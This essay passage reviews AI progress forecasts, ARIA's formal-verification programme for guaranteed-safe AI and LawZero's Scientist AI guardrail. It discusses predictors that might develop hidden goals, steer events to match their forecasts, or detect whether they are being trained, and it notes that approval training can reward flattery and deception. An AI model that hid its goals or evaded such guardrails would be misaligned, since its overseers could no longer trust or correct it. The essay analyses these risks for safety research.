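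METR's standard tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November tests included some tasks that lacked these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for guaranteed-safe AI because a proof of safety is meaningful only once somebody has decided which outcomes are acceptable.

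The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

### AI that speeds up AI research

These trends could steepen if AI takes over AI research. Anthropic has published a graph of the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation over time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if this trend continues, a company could prefer AI researchers to human ones by late 2027.

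The share of the work that AI does differs from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the gain in speed itself. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic's rate of progress on Epoch's index also roughly doubled after October 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further.

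Outsiders cannot check this well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Even so, forecasters have rarely revised their forecasts so quickly in response to a document.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report within a week. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning that a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and his model had given less than a 4% chance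 of the speed-up that METR's report implied.

The forecast moved this far in three months, so it could also move back. The group's simpler methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of them rely on Anthropic's reports about itself. The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%.

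Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration of AI research keeps compounding, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because research also needs computing power for experiments. He argues that a shortage of computing power could still prevent the next doubling of research speed, even though it has not prevented one so far.

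Paul Christiano went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November to warn about how fast AI was advancing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can do all remote work, or even overthrow governments, might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but it might not.

Past forecasts give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Dalrymple had underestimated every frontier model for a year before ARIA changed course, and Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in April 2026 and again in August and November. *AI 2027* is the exception, as it did not underestimate the pace of progress. However, all of these forecasters relied partly on METR's measurements, so their surprises are not independent.

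### A short and a long forecast in the timing condition

The invented project from earlier illustrates the effect on a safe system. It takes three years to build and two to deploy once helper AI exists, with a lag of one year. For the short forecast, suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027 and serves as the helper, and the first dangerous system follows at the start of 2028, when AI may be able to do all white-collar work. For the long forecast, suppose the first dangerous system arrives at the start of 2040. Good helpers might exist years or only months before that, so the table includes a gradual and a sudden version.

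| | Short forecast | Long, gradual | Long, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper AI | Mid-2027 | Start of 2035 | Mid-2039 |
| First dangerous system | Start of 2028 | Start of 2040 | Start of 2040 |
| Dangerous AI widespread | Start of 2029 | Start of 2041 | Start of 2041 |
| Safe system works | Mid-2032 | Start of 2040 | Mid-2044 |
| Delay needed | 3.5 years | None | 3.5 years |
| Delay needed if the first dangerous system is fatal | 4.5 years | None, with no margin | 4.5 years |

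The short forecast and the sudden long one are twelve years apart but require the same delay, because the delay depends only on the gap between helper AI and dangerous AI. Doubts about runaway progress, such as Davidson's, therefore matter more here than the forecast dates.

If dangerous AI arrives later, people do have more time for work they can do without advanced AI, such as writing specifications or negotiating treaties. A later arrival would also help a plan with fixed dates. Dalrymple's 2024 figures imply that a safe system would be ready between 2038 and 2041. That is ten to thirteen years after the first dangerous system on the short forecast, and between two years before and one year after it on the long forecast.

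Builders could also start with the models they have, as ARIA is doing. If the models available at the start of 2026 were good enough for the whole project, the safe system would work by the start of 2031, and the delay needed on the short forecast would fall from three and a half years to two. METR's results make it doubtful that those models are good enough for the parts that depend on judgment. Alternatively, a superhuman researcher might do three years of building in about four months, which would leave the project about ten months late. Even if the building took no time, the project would still be six months late, because people would need two years to put the system into use.

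## 2024 to 2026: which parts of a safety guarantee AI has made faster

A superhuman AI researcher could do three years of building in a few months only if AI can speed up every part of the work. For guaranteed-safe AI, the work consists of writing a world model, agreeing on a specification and proving that the system meets it. AI has become much faster at writing the proofs. It can also draft models and specifications, but people still have to decide whether the drafts are right.

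### Levels of assurance

For each of the three parts, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: a proof that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed |
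| Specification | 0: none | 5: rules that AI puts together from parts, all of which people audit | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: testing that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

One system can mix levels. Its designers might prove that a sensor works in every possible world, but nobody can write such a proof for human society.

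A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers can stop after a limited time and calculate how much they have left untested. At level 9, they have a proven upper limit on the chance of failure. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people can rely on a checking program of a few hundred lines without understanding the proof.

AI could in principle reach most levels of the verifier scale without human help, but on the other two scales it soon needs people. A level 2 world model comes from machine learning, and its makers test whether it gives enough weight to theories that scientists have proposed. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Level 4 would replace their judgment with proofs that the model follows from the laws of physics, which would take an immense amount of computation. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough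 to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

### From 27 person-years to a few weeks

Verification was slow before AI could help. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, according to ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals. seL4 has 9,300 lines of code, so they verified about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

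Writing software without proofs has meanwhile become very quick. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If verification stayed as slow as it was for seL4, people could verify a shrinking share of the code they run.

AI has also started to get better at proving that programs are correct. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks, researchers gave ordinary language models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, which are three languages for writing verified programs. The rates probably differ partly because Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out. The models are more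 than a year old, so current ones would presumably do better.

A success rate of 27% is less bad for this purpose than it sounds, because the checker rejects failed proofs and the AI can try again. A failed attempt uses only computing time. The benchmark's larger weakness is that somebody had already written the specifications.

There is also evidence from widely used software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting teams to apply for ARIA's funding, describes how developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in that language. Zlib is a compression library found in almost every computer. They then proved that compressing a file and decompressing it always gives back the original. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. The letter does not report the hours or computing costs, so the gain over seL4 is hard to measure. The proof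 covers the new version, not the copies of zlib already in use, which somebody would have to replace.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports on VeriStruct, which uses AI to verify data structures such as linked lists and hash maps. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in eleven modules. These are standard components with well-understood behaviour, and they are much simpler than a whole operating system. But a team of experts would once have needed months for work of this kind, and the effort required is now falling quickly.

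### Hard to find, cheap to check

As with Dalrymple's gatekeeper, a small program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. For systems that control physical equipment, engineers often use a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property they want. The best-known kind, a *Lyapunov function*, gives every state of the system a number, much like energy, that falls until the system settles.

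Suppose an AI controls an electricity grid. Let x be the distance of the grid's frequency from its target, and y the imbalance between supply and demand, both in invented units. Each second, half of the old frequency error dies away, the imbalance adds to what is left, and the controller halves the imbalance. Writing x′ and y′ for the values one second later,

x′ = 0.5x + y and y′ = 0.5y.

The grid is safe while x stays between −1 and 1. An engineer might first try x² + y² as the certificate, but that doesn't work. If the grid starts at x = 0 and y = 1, this number rises from 1 to 1.25 in the first second. A better choice is

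V = x² + 4y².

Every second, V falls by

V − V′ = (0.5x − y)² + 0.5x² + y².

Squares are never negative, and these squares add up to zero only if x and y are both zero. V therefore keeps falling until the grid is perfectly balanced. If V starts at 1 or less, it never rises above 1. Since x² is never larger than V, x never leaves the safe range.

Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying out the brackets, while finding the 4 takes trial and error or more algebra. Nobody could write V by hand for a system with thousands of variables and a neural network as the controller. Ammann wants AI to train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, which a small trusted program would check. The theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include one at the University of Birmingham on related certificates for systems that behave partly at random.

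### What the model leaves out

The grid proof is correct, but suppose its model omits the possibility that a power station fails and adds 2 to the imbalance. If the station fails while the grid is perfectly balanced, x reaches 2 a second later, twice the safe limit. Faster proofs do not help with this, because somebody has to know that stations fail, how much power each one supplies and how many might fail together.

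Andrew Dickson made a general case of this kind in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof about symbols holds for the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. In his view, the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems that are too complicated to model and whose starting conditions nobody could measure well enough. He also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time.

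Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it worthless. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. The history of engineering partly supports this argument. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later helped cut that rate to below 0.4%, though bridge builders could learn from each collapse.

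Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible, because otherwise the plans would fail. This is a good answer to the claim that such models can never exist, but it gives little reason to expect a safe system first, because the first sufficiently accurate model might be inside the dangerous AI. An attacker may also need to know less than a defender, since it can choose the part of the world it understands best, while the defender's model must cover every part an attacker might use.

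A simple case from the same paper shows how quickly small errors add up. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, then in the real world it will do so with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the hourly chance of error, is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 98% for a week, 42% for a year and almost nothing for ten years. A 99% guarantee for ten years would require an hourly chance of error below about one in nine million. These percentages are lower limits on the chance of avoiding harm, because a model can be wrong without anyone being harmed.

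This is a good argument for the one-week limit in the Open Agency Architecture. But renewing a weekly proof for a year brings the guarantee back down to 42% unless people use the renewals to find and correct errors in the model, so the audit has to continue. The backup controller in Dalrymple's revised thesis would work for a self-driving car, which can pull over, but it is less clear what a safe backup would be for a system protecting the world from attack.

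According to the paper, people are especially hard to model because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, and probably not one that anyone could understand. The paper proposes describing a range of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A car's designers could assume that a pedestrian may step in any direction but cannot run at fifty miles an hour. For a protective system, the range has to include what people might do to defeat it. If the designers allow for everything a clever attacker might do, there may be no policy for which the proof holds, but the guarantee does not cover any action they leave out.

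AI can help draft models faster. Language models can write them as programs that combine code with probabilities, and Bengio favours neural networks that learn many competing theories from data. But much of the information needed to build a model isn't written down. HASH, a start-up with ARIA funding, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains while modelling that one industry's logistics.

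### Turning wishes into specifications

The specification has a similar problem, which Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, considers the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. He uses the term *intent formalization* for turning what somebody wants into statements that a computer can check. Even a simple request can be ambiguous. Someone who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. If the AI guesses wrong, it can write a valid proof for a program that does the wrong thing.

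A specification can fail by rejecting correct results or by accepting incorrect ones. Researchers can test for the first failure by checking whether the specification accepts answers they know are right. To test for the second, they alter those answers and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated test found the gap, and the fix was to also require that every shared element appear in the result. The zlib theorem has a similar limit, because by itself it would hold for a program that never compressed anything.

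AI has made this work faster too, mostly for small programs. Conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in a well-known collection of real Java bugs. TiCoder generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for an input for which they give different outputs. The user picks the right output, and TiCoder discards the programs that gave a wrong one. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. 3DGen has turned the written standards for 20 internet message formats into formal descriptions, which other software uses to produce verified code.

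All these cases had a standard to follow or a user who could recognise the right answer. Lahiri stresses that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. The problems he lists as open include handling software that interacts with other systems or changes over time, and deciding which questions are worth a user's attention. TiCoder's method takes a lot of computation for large programs because it has to generate so many alternatives.

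The "users" of a system that protects the world would be a large number of governments and citizens who want different things. They might disagree about whether the system should be allowed to shut down a power station to stop somebody training a dangerous AI, or about which risks to bystanders are acceptable. AI can produce thousands of such questions and suggest answers, but it cannot settle people's disagreements for them.

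Safety specifications also need to be more accurate as AI becomes more capable. Because "harm" has no exact definition, designers may substitute something they can measure, such as the number of people who go to hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable system plans around it. A system told to reduce hospital visits might make hospitals harder to reach. Some of the time AI saves in writing a specification therefore goes into making it more precise.

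Some useful tasks avoid most of these difficulties. The same paper suggests computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Each specification concerns one machine. Society would still have to agree on which pathogens to list, but that is much easier than defining harm.

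### ARIA's toolkit

After changing strategy, ARIA focused on tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs together while people supervise. In 2025 it offered £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). Ammann describes four parts.

The first is the common modelling language that the programme set out to build in 2024. To describe a power grid, the language has to combine on/off switches, continuously varying currents, partly random weather and perhaps a neural network controller. The intended result is a definition about as long as a dissertation. Several of the theorists' projects, including Vanessa Kosoy's, have closed, and others are still active.

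The second part is a database for proofs. To record that a controller keeps the frequency within limits, an agent has to supply a proof, which the database checks before accepting the entry. Other agents can then build on the result without repeating the work. Each agent has its own copy of the database, so thousands could work in parallel. When two changes conflict, the database identifies the requirement they violate together.

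The third part helps people understand and direct what the agents produce. It might show a grid operator an unexpected case that a specification permits, or an assumption that nobody has examined. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these most carefully. The goal is for a small team to supervise a much larger number of agents.

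Researchers working on the fourth part, institutions, are studying how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks, and how a regulator could be sure that a proof applies to the system it is reviewing. The toolkit could better inform these discussions, but it cannot increase how often parliaments or treaty conferences meet.

### Eight projects

ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each, and is accepting applications from more teams.

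Under the call for proposals, a typical team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint. The team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent security testers try to break it for a week, and the team spends the last week studying their report and choosing its next target. At the rate seL4 was verified, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. If they can verify several thousand, AI will have made them at least twenty times faster on real software, which would be better evidence than any benchmark.

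One suggested target is the part of an SSH server that handles data from people who haven't logged in. Administrators use SSH to log in to distant computers, and a flaw in it could expose millions of machines. The team would prove that no sequence of bytes from an outsider can crash the program or bypass the login. A more ambitious version would replace the whole server. Another suggested target is the software that decides which devices may connect to a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices get access, provided that whoever issues the devices' identities does so correctly.

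ARIA pays for attacks on software proved to meet its specification because the specification may be incomplete, the team may have overlooked a way in, or an assumption may fail in use. Even basic information can be missing, such as a precise description of how the processor behaves. Chip designers usually describe this in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and two teams can implement the same passage differently. A program with a correct proof may therefore still be open to attack through the chip it runs on.

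### How far this is from a protective system

If the projects succeed, they will produce strong guarantees for individual components. Computer networks suit the method best, because people designed every part of them and could in principle describe all their behaviour. But ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software in every computer would leave most of that cost.

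*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* devotes only a few lines to its one world-scale example, an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. That AI would need a world model covering the climate and its response to human intervention. ARIA's current aims for climate modelling are much more modest. For climate models and similar scientific work, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. That would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions.

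A protective system would be harder still because, unlike work on the climate, it would have to account for adversaries trying to outwit it. ARIA does not plan to build such a system in its programme, which ends in late 2027. Nobody has published a world model of the necessary scope, or a specification that governments have agreed to. Work on both is at a much earlier stage than work on the proofs, and I don't expect faster theorem proving to change that.

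 The slowest step is the human one, in which people audit the world model and agree on the specification.

Suppose the three years of building in the invented project from earlier consist of a year of proofs, a year of drafting the model and specification, and a year in which people audit them and reach agreement. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster and the drafting ten times faster, the building takes about 1.1 years, 90% of which is the audit. On the short forecast, the delay needed falls from 3.5 years to about 1.6.

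AI can also shorten the audit by directing people to the doubtful parts, much as the automated test found the empty list. If that halved the audit time, the project would gain another six months, while making the proofs another hundred times faster would save less than four days. But the more of the audit people leave to AI, the more they have to trust it, and the guarantee was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

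## 2023 to 2026: bounded systems built from ordinary models

If the slowest step is people checking a written world model and agreeing on a specification, builders could save time by skipping the written model and accepting weaker assurance. Several researchers have designed bounded systems like this, using much the same methods that companies use for language models.

In February 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London company Conjecture proposed *cognitive emulation*, which the title of their post called naive. Their system would solve problems in steps that resemble human reasoning and do as little as possible inside neural networks that nobody understands. Its abilities and limits would be roughly human, so people could predict what it couldn't do. In April 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had co-written the explainer of davidad's plan, proposed *constructability*.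 Language models would write an AI as ordinary program code, which people could read and correct piece by piece. The post's title said this might be feasible in the near future but gave no year. Neither idea has yet produced a system that could stabilize the world, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that people cannot read.

Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI* has much more funding. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build Scientist AI. It is also a neural network whose inner workings nobody can read, and Bengio hopes to make it safe by changing what it learns to do.

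### Learning what is true instead of what people say

A language model first learns to continue human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can give it goals nobody intended. People want to survive and get their way, so a good imitation of people may act as if it wants these things too. Training for approval rewards flattery and may reward deception. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the AI he proposes instead to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

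The core of Scientist AI is a *predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word.

Before training the predictor, LawZero has to rewrite the data, a step it calls *contextualization*. It enters measurements, proven theorems and the results of running code as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it, with the source and date. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim. The predictor would learn more about the people who make the claim, and would have to work out separately whether it is true.

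It does this by treating the truth of the claim as one possible explanation for why people make it. Suppose a company says that its drug works. Drug companies might say this 80% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, so the statement raises a 50% probability that the drug works to only 57%. If an independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time then agrees, the probability rises to 92%. These figures are invented, but the calculation is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Nobody can calculate exactly what such reasoning would give for the whole dataset, so the network learns to approximate it.

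A second component, the *explainer*, generates intermediate statements that might help with a hard question. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor can reject its statements and people can read them afterwards.

The other main requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian team's footballer who is asked to predict the result of his own match. He could predict a defeat and then play badly to make it happen. A predictor rewarded for correct forecasts might similarly learn to influence events to match them. Scientist AI instead learns from a fixed dataset, which its answers cannot change during training. If asked, it can still estimate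 what would happen if it gave a particular answer, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that making such estimates accurate is still an open problem.

### How it would block an action

The predictor would first serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. When an AI agent proposes an action, such as running a program or sending an email, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause any of the harms the designers have listed. If the risk is too high, ordinary software blocks the action. The guardrail would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*.

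The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance, but before releasing this number, the software checks how likely harm would be if the user saw it. That estimate is 30%, so the user gets only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

The test compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If p₁ is the chance of harm after release and p₀ the chance after withholding, the software calculates

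Δ = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen limit α. If the chance of harm in the toxin example were 1% without the answer, Δ would be about 3.7. A limit of 1 would let the odds of harm grow by a factor of at most 2.7, so the software would withhold the answer by a wide margin.

Because the test uses odds, it can heavily penalize small increases in the risk of a rare disaster. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in ten million scores about as badly as one that raises it from 1% to 50%. In practice, the designers round very small probabilities up to a minimum, and a minimum above one in ten million would hide the first increase.

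This takes much less work than the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's design. Nobody has to write down how the world behaves, because the network has learned it from data, and the designers can describe the harms in ordinary language. If a description is ambiguous, the predictor is supposed to consider the dangerous readings too. But because the world model is learned, nobody can check it before relying on it.

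### The safety argument

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical case for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and his colleagues examine how likely training is to produce a *dangerous predictor*, defined as one that, even with its guardrail, would raise the odds of a chosen harm beyond a chosen limit. This limit applies to everything the system does over its period of use, while α applies to one answer at a time.

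The argument assumes that serious harm takes coordination. To help an AI escape human control, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times, in ways that fit together. A network with random initial settings is very unlikely to do this by accident. Training is consequence-invariant, so it doesn't reward a network for getting closer to such a pattern.

To turn this into a bound, the paper groups all possible predictors into bands with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

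P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within any band, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, so the average across bands is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of a hundred million, the bound would be one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

Everything therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For R, they offer the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

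0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The caveat matters because one network answers all 10,000 questions, so a single flaw can affect every answer. If one predictor in a thousand has a blind spot for slow manipulation, that predictor might misjudge all the dangerous messages, in which case R would be at least one in a thousand.

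An appendix to the paper tries to deal with this by estimating how crowded the bands are. In simplified form, the chance of a dangerous predictor within a band is at most

exp(K + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of different questions the predictor can answer, and N is the number of error patterns that would lead to the harm. K covers any advantage that the starting settings or training give dangerous predictors, and Ψ measures how rare the harmful patterns are. Because d is enormous, even a modest Ψ gives a tiny probability. With d at a million and Ψ at 0.001, the last term alone contributes a factor of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But if Ψ is one in a million, the factor is e⁻¹, or about 37%. According to the appendix, Ψ can become very small when training hardly penalizes the harmful errors, which could well be true of errors from a shared blind spot.

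The argument that C is small depends on consequence invariance. Its formal definition requires, roughly, that a predictor's answers stay the same when future outcomes that were initially equally likely are swapped. The paper illustrates this with a number that moves up or down at random, partly influenced by published forecasts. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It can still steer the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The definition therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not quite all.

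The theorem requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained network will have lopsided errors. Even so, Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say it is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, but they believe developers can satisfy it by designing the training objective correctly.

To check the rest, the paper suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would prove little, because the dangerous ones are supposed to be too rare to find. Sampling R directly is also difficult, because R describes untrained networks that happen to have low error, and random settings almost never produce one.

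### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but not isolated mistakes, several predictors working together, or people who use an honest predictor for harmful purposes. It also measures danger by the evidence in the dataset rather than by what is true. If the data contain nothing about a new kind of weapon, the predictor could honestly rate a dangerous action as safe and the theorem would still hold. This is the same problem as the missing power station in the grid example, except that here engineers have no written model they could check for the gap.

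Even a perfect predictor might allow too much risk, because small risks can add up. Suppose each answer is allowed to raise the log-odds of a disaster by up to 0.01. If these increases simply add, a thousand answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million chance into roughly 2%. Bengio and colleagues list the absence of such a build-up as a separate condition to check for each use. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget over time, but leave the details to future work.

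The guardrail also depends on inaction being the safe choice. That is usually true for a chatbot, but much less so for a system defending a hospital's network during an attack, where blocking a defensive action could be the worst choice. A protective system would have to handle exactly these cases, and the paper says they need a separate analysis.

A network might also contain knowledge that does not appear in its output. The explainer helps because it must give its reasoning in sentences that people can inspect, and training penalizes explanations that do not support the conclusion. But knowledge that the network cannot express in words might stay hidden, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem.

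Their paper contains no experiments and no finished method for contextualization, only a list of what the method must achieve. An experiment on LawZero's research page tested ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, rather than Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while they processed one sentence, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise. The models could identify which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a model's activity during training and add noise when it is in use, so a model might be able to detect whether it is being trained, which is a reason to worry about today's models.

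The public evidence for Scientist AI's design is almost entirely mathematical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) fairly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. For now, Scientist AI is a bounded system. It could count as guaranteed-safe only if somebody found trustworthy values for C and R and showed that the remaining conditions held.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

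Companies want AI that gets things done, and a predictor only answers questions. Bengio told Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, that he had put too much emphasis on the lack of agency when presenting the idea. Once an honest predictor exists, software can ask it, for each possible action *a*,

P(the user's goal is achieved and nobody is harmed, if the agent does *a*),

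and then carry out the action with the highest probability. The goals would be in the software, where people could read them. Bengio said that much the same mathematics could give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The July paper leaves agents out, however, and LawZero describes them as current research.

It may be too easy to turn a predictor into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper in which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the original Scientist AI, sharply distinguished agents from predictors. A reader on LessWrong objected that an AI which only rates chess moves becomes a chess player, with no change to the AI itself, as soon as someone plays its top-rated moves. The July paper partly accepts this, since its guarantee is about hidden goals and does not stop anyone from openly giving the system goals.

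The predictor's errors also matter much more in an agent than in a guardrail. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. If another AI proposes 100 harmful actions to a guardrail, there is about a 1% chance that any of them gets through. But if an agent's search for the best plan covers a million harmful ones, about 100 will look safe, and it may well choose one of those. Bengio and colleagues, discussing the designers' list of harms, write that a definition of harm that could withstand this sort of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It is less clear that an agent could work with an imperfect definition, which they say is enough for the guardrail.

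The predictor can also be used without an agent. LawZero expects it to propose hypotheses for researchers, including those who work on AI safety. An AI that gave honest answers about alignment would be very valuable to them, because one of the main worries about helper AI is that people cannot trust its work. For example, it could estimate how likely each assumption in someone else's world model is to be wrong, which would speed up the audit that guaranteed-safe AI requires.

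### The schedule and the money

By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio told Wiblin that "in the coming year or two" the project needed a lot of engineering, more computing power and more staff to build the system faster and demonstrate it convincingly. He hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. Training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

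LawZero still had only about 40 staff in July. It wanted 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). It had not decided on its final product. It aimed first to build a guardrail that could be attached to existing models, perhaps with partners such as the Canadian company Cohere, and might later build a completely new model.

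In September, Canada and Germany together promised LawZero C$300 million (about US$216 million), though LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing power from two Canadian data centre companies. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

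To help judge whether that is soon enough, the table compares Bengio's year or two, counted from April 2026, with the short forecast used earlier, in which the first dangerous system appears at the start of 2028 and dangerous AI is widespread a year later. The two deployment times, six months and two years, are invented. Six months might be enough if a few leading companies added the guardrail to their own systems, and two years comes from the earlier example.

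| Engineering | Deployment | Guardrail in use | Compared with first dangerous system | Compared with dangerous AI widespread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | October 2027 | 3 months early | 15 months early |
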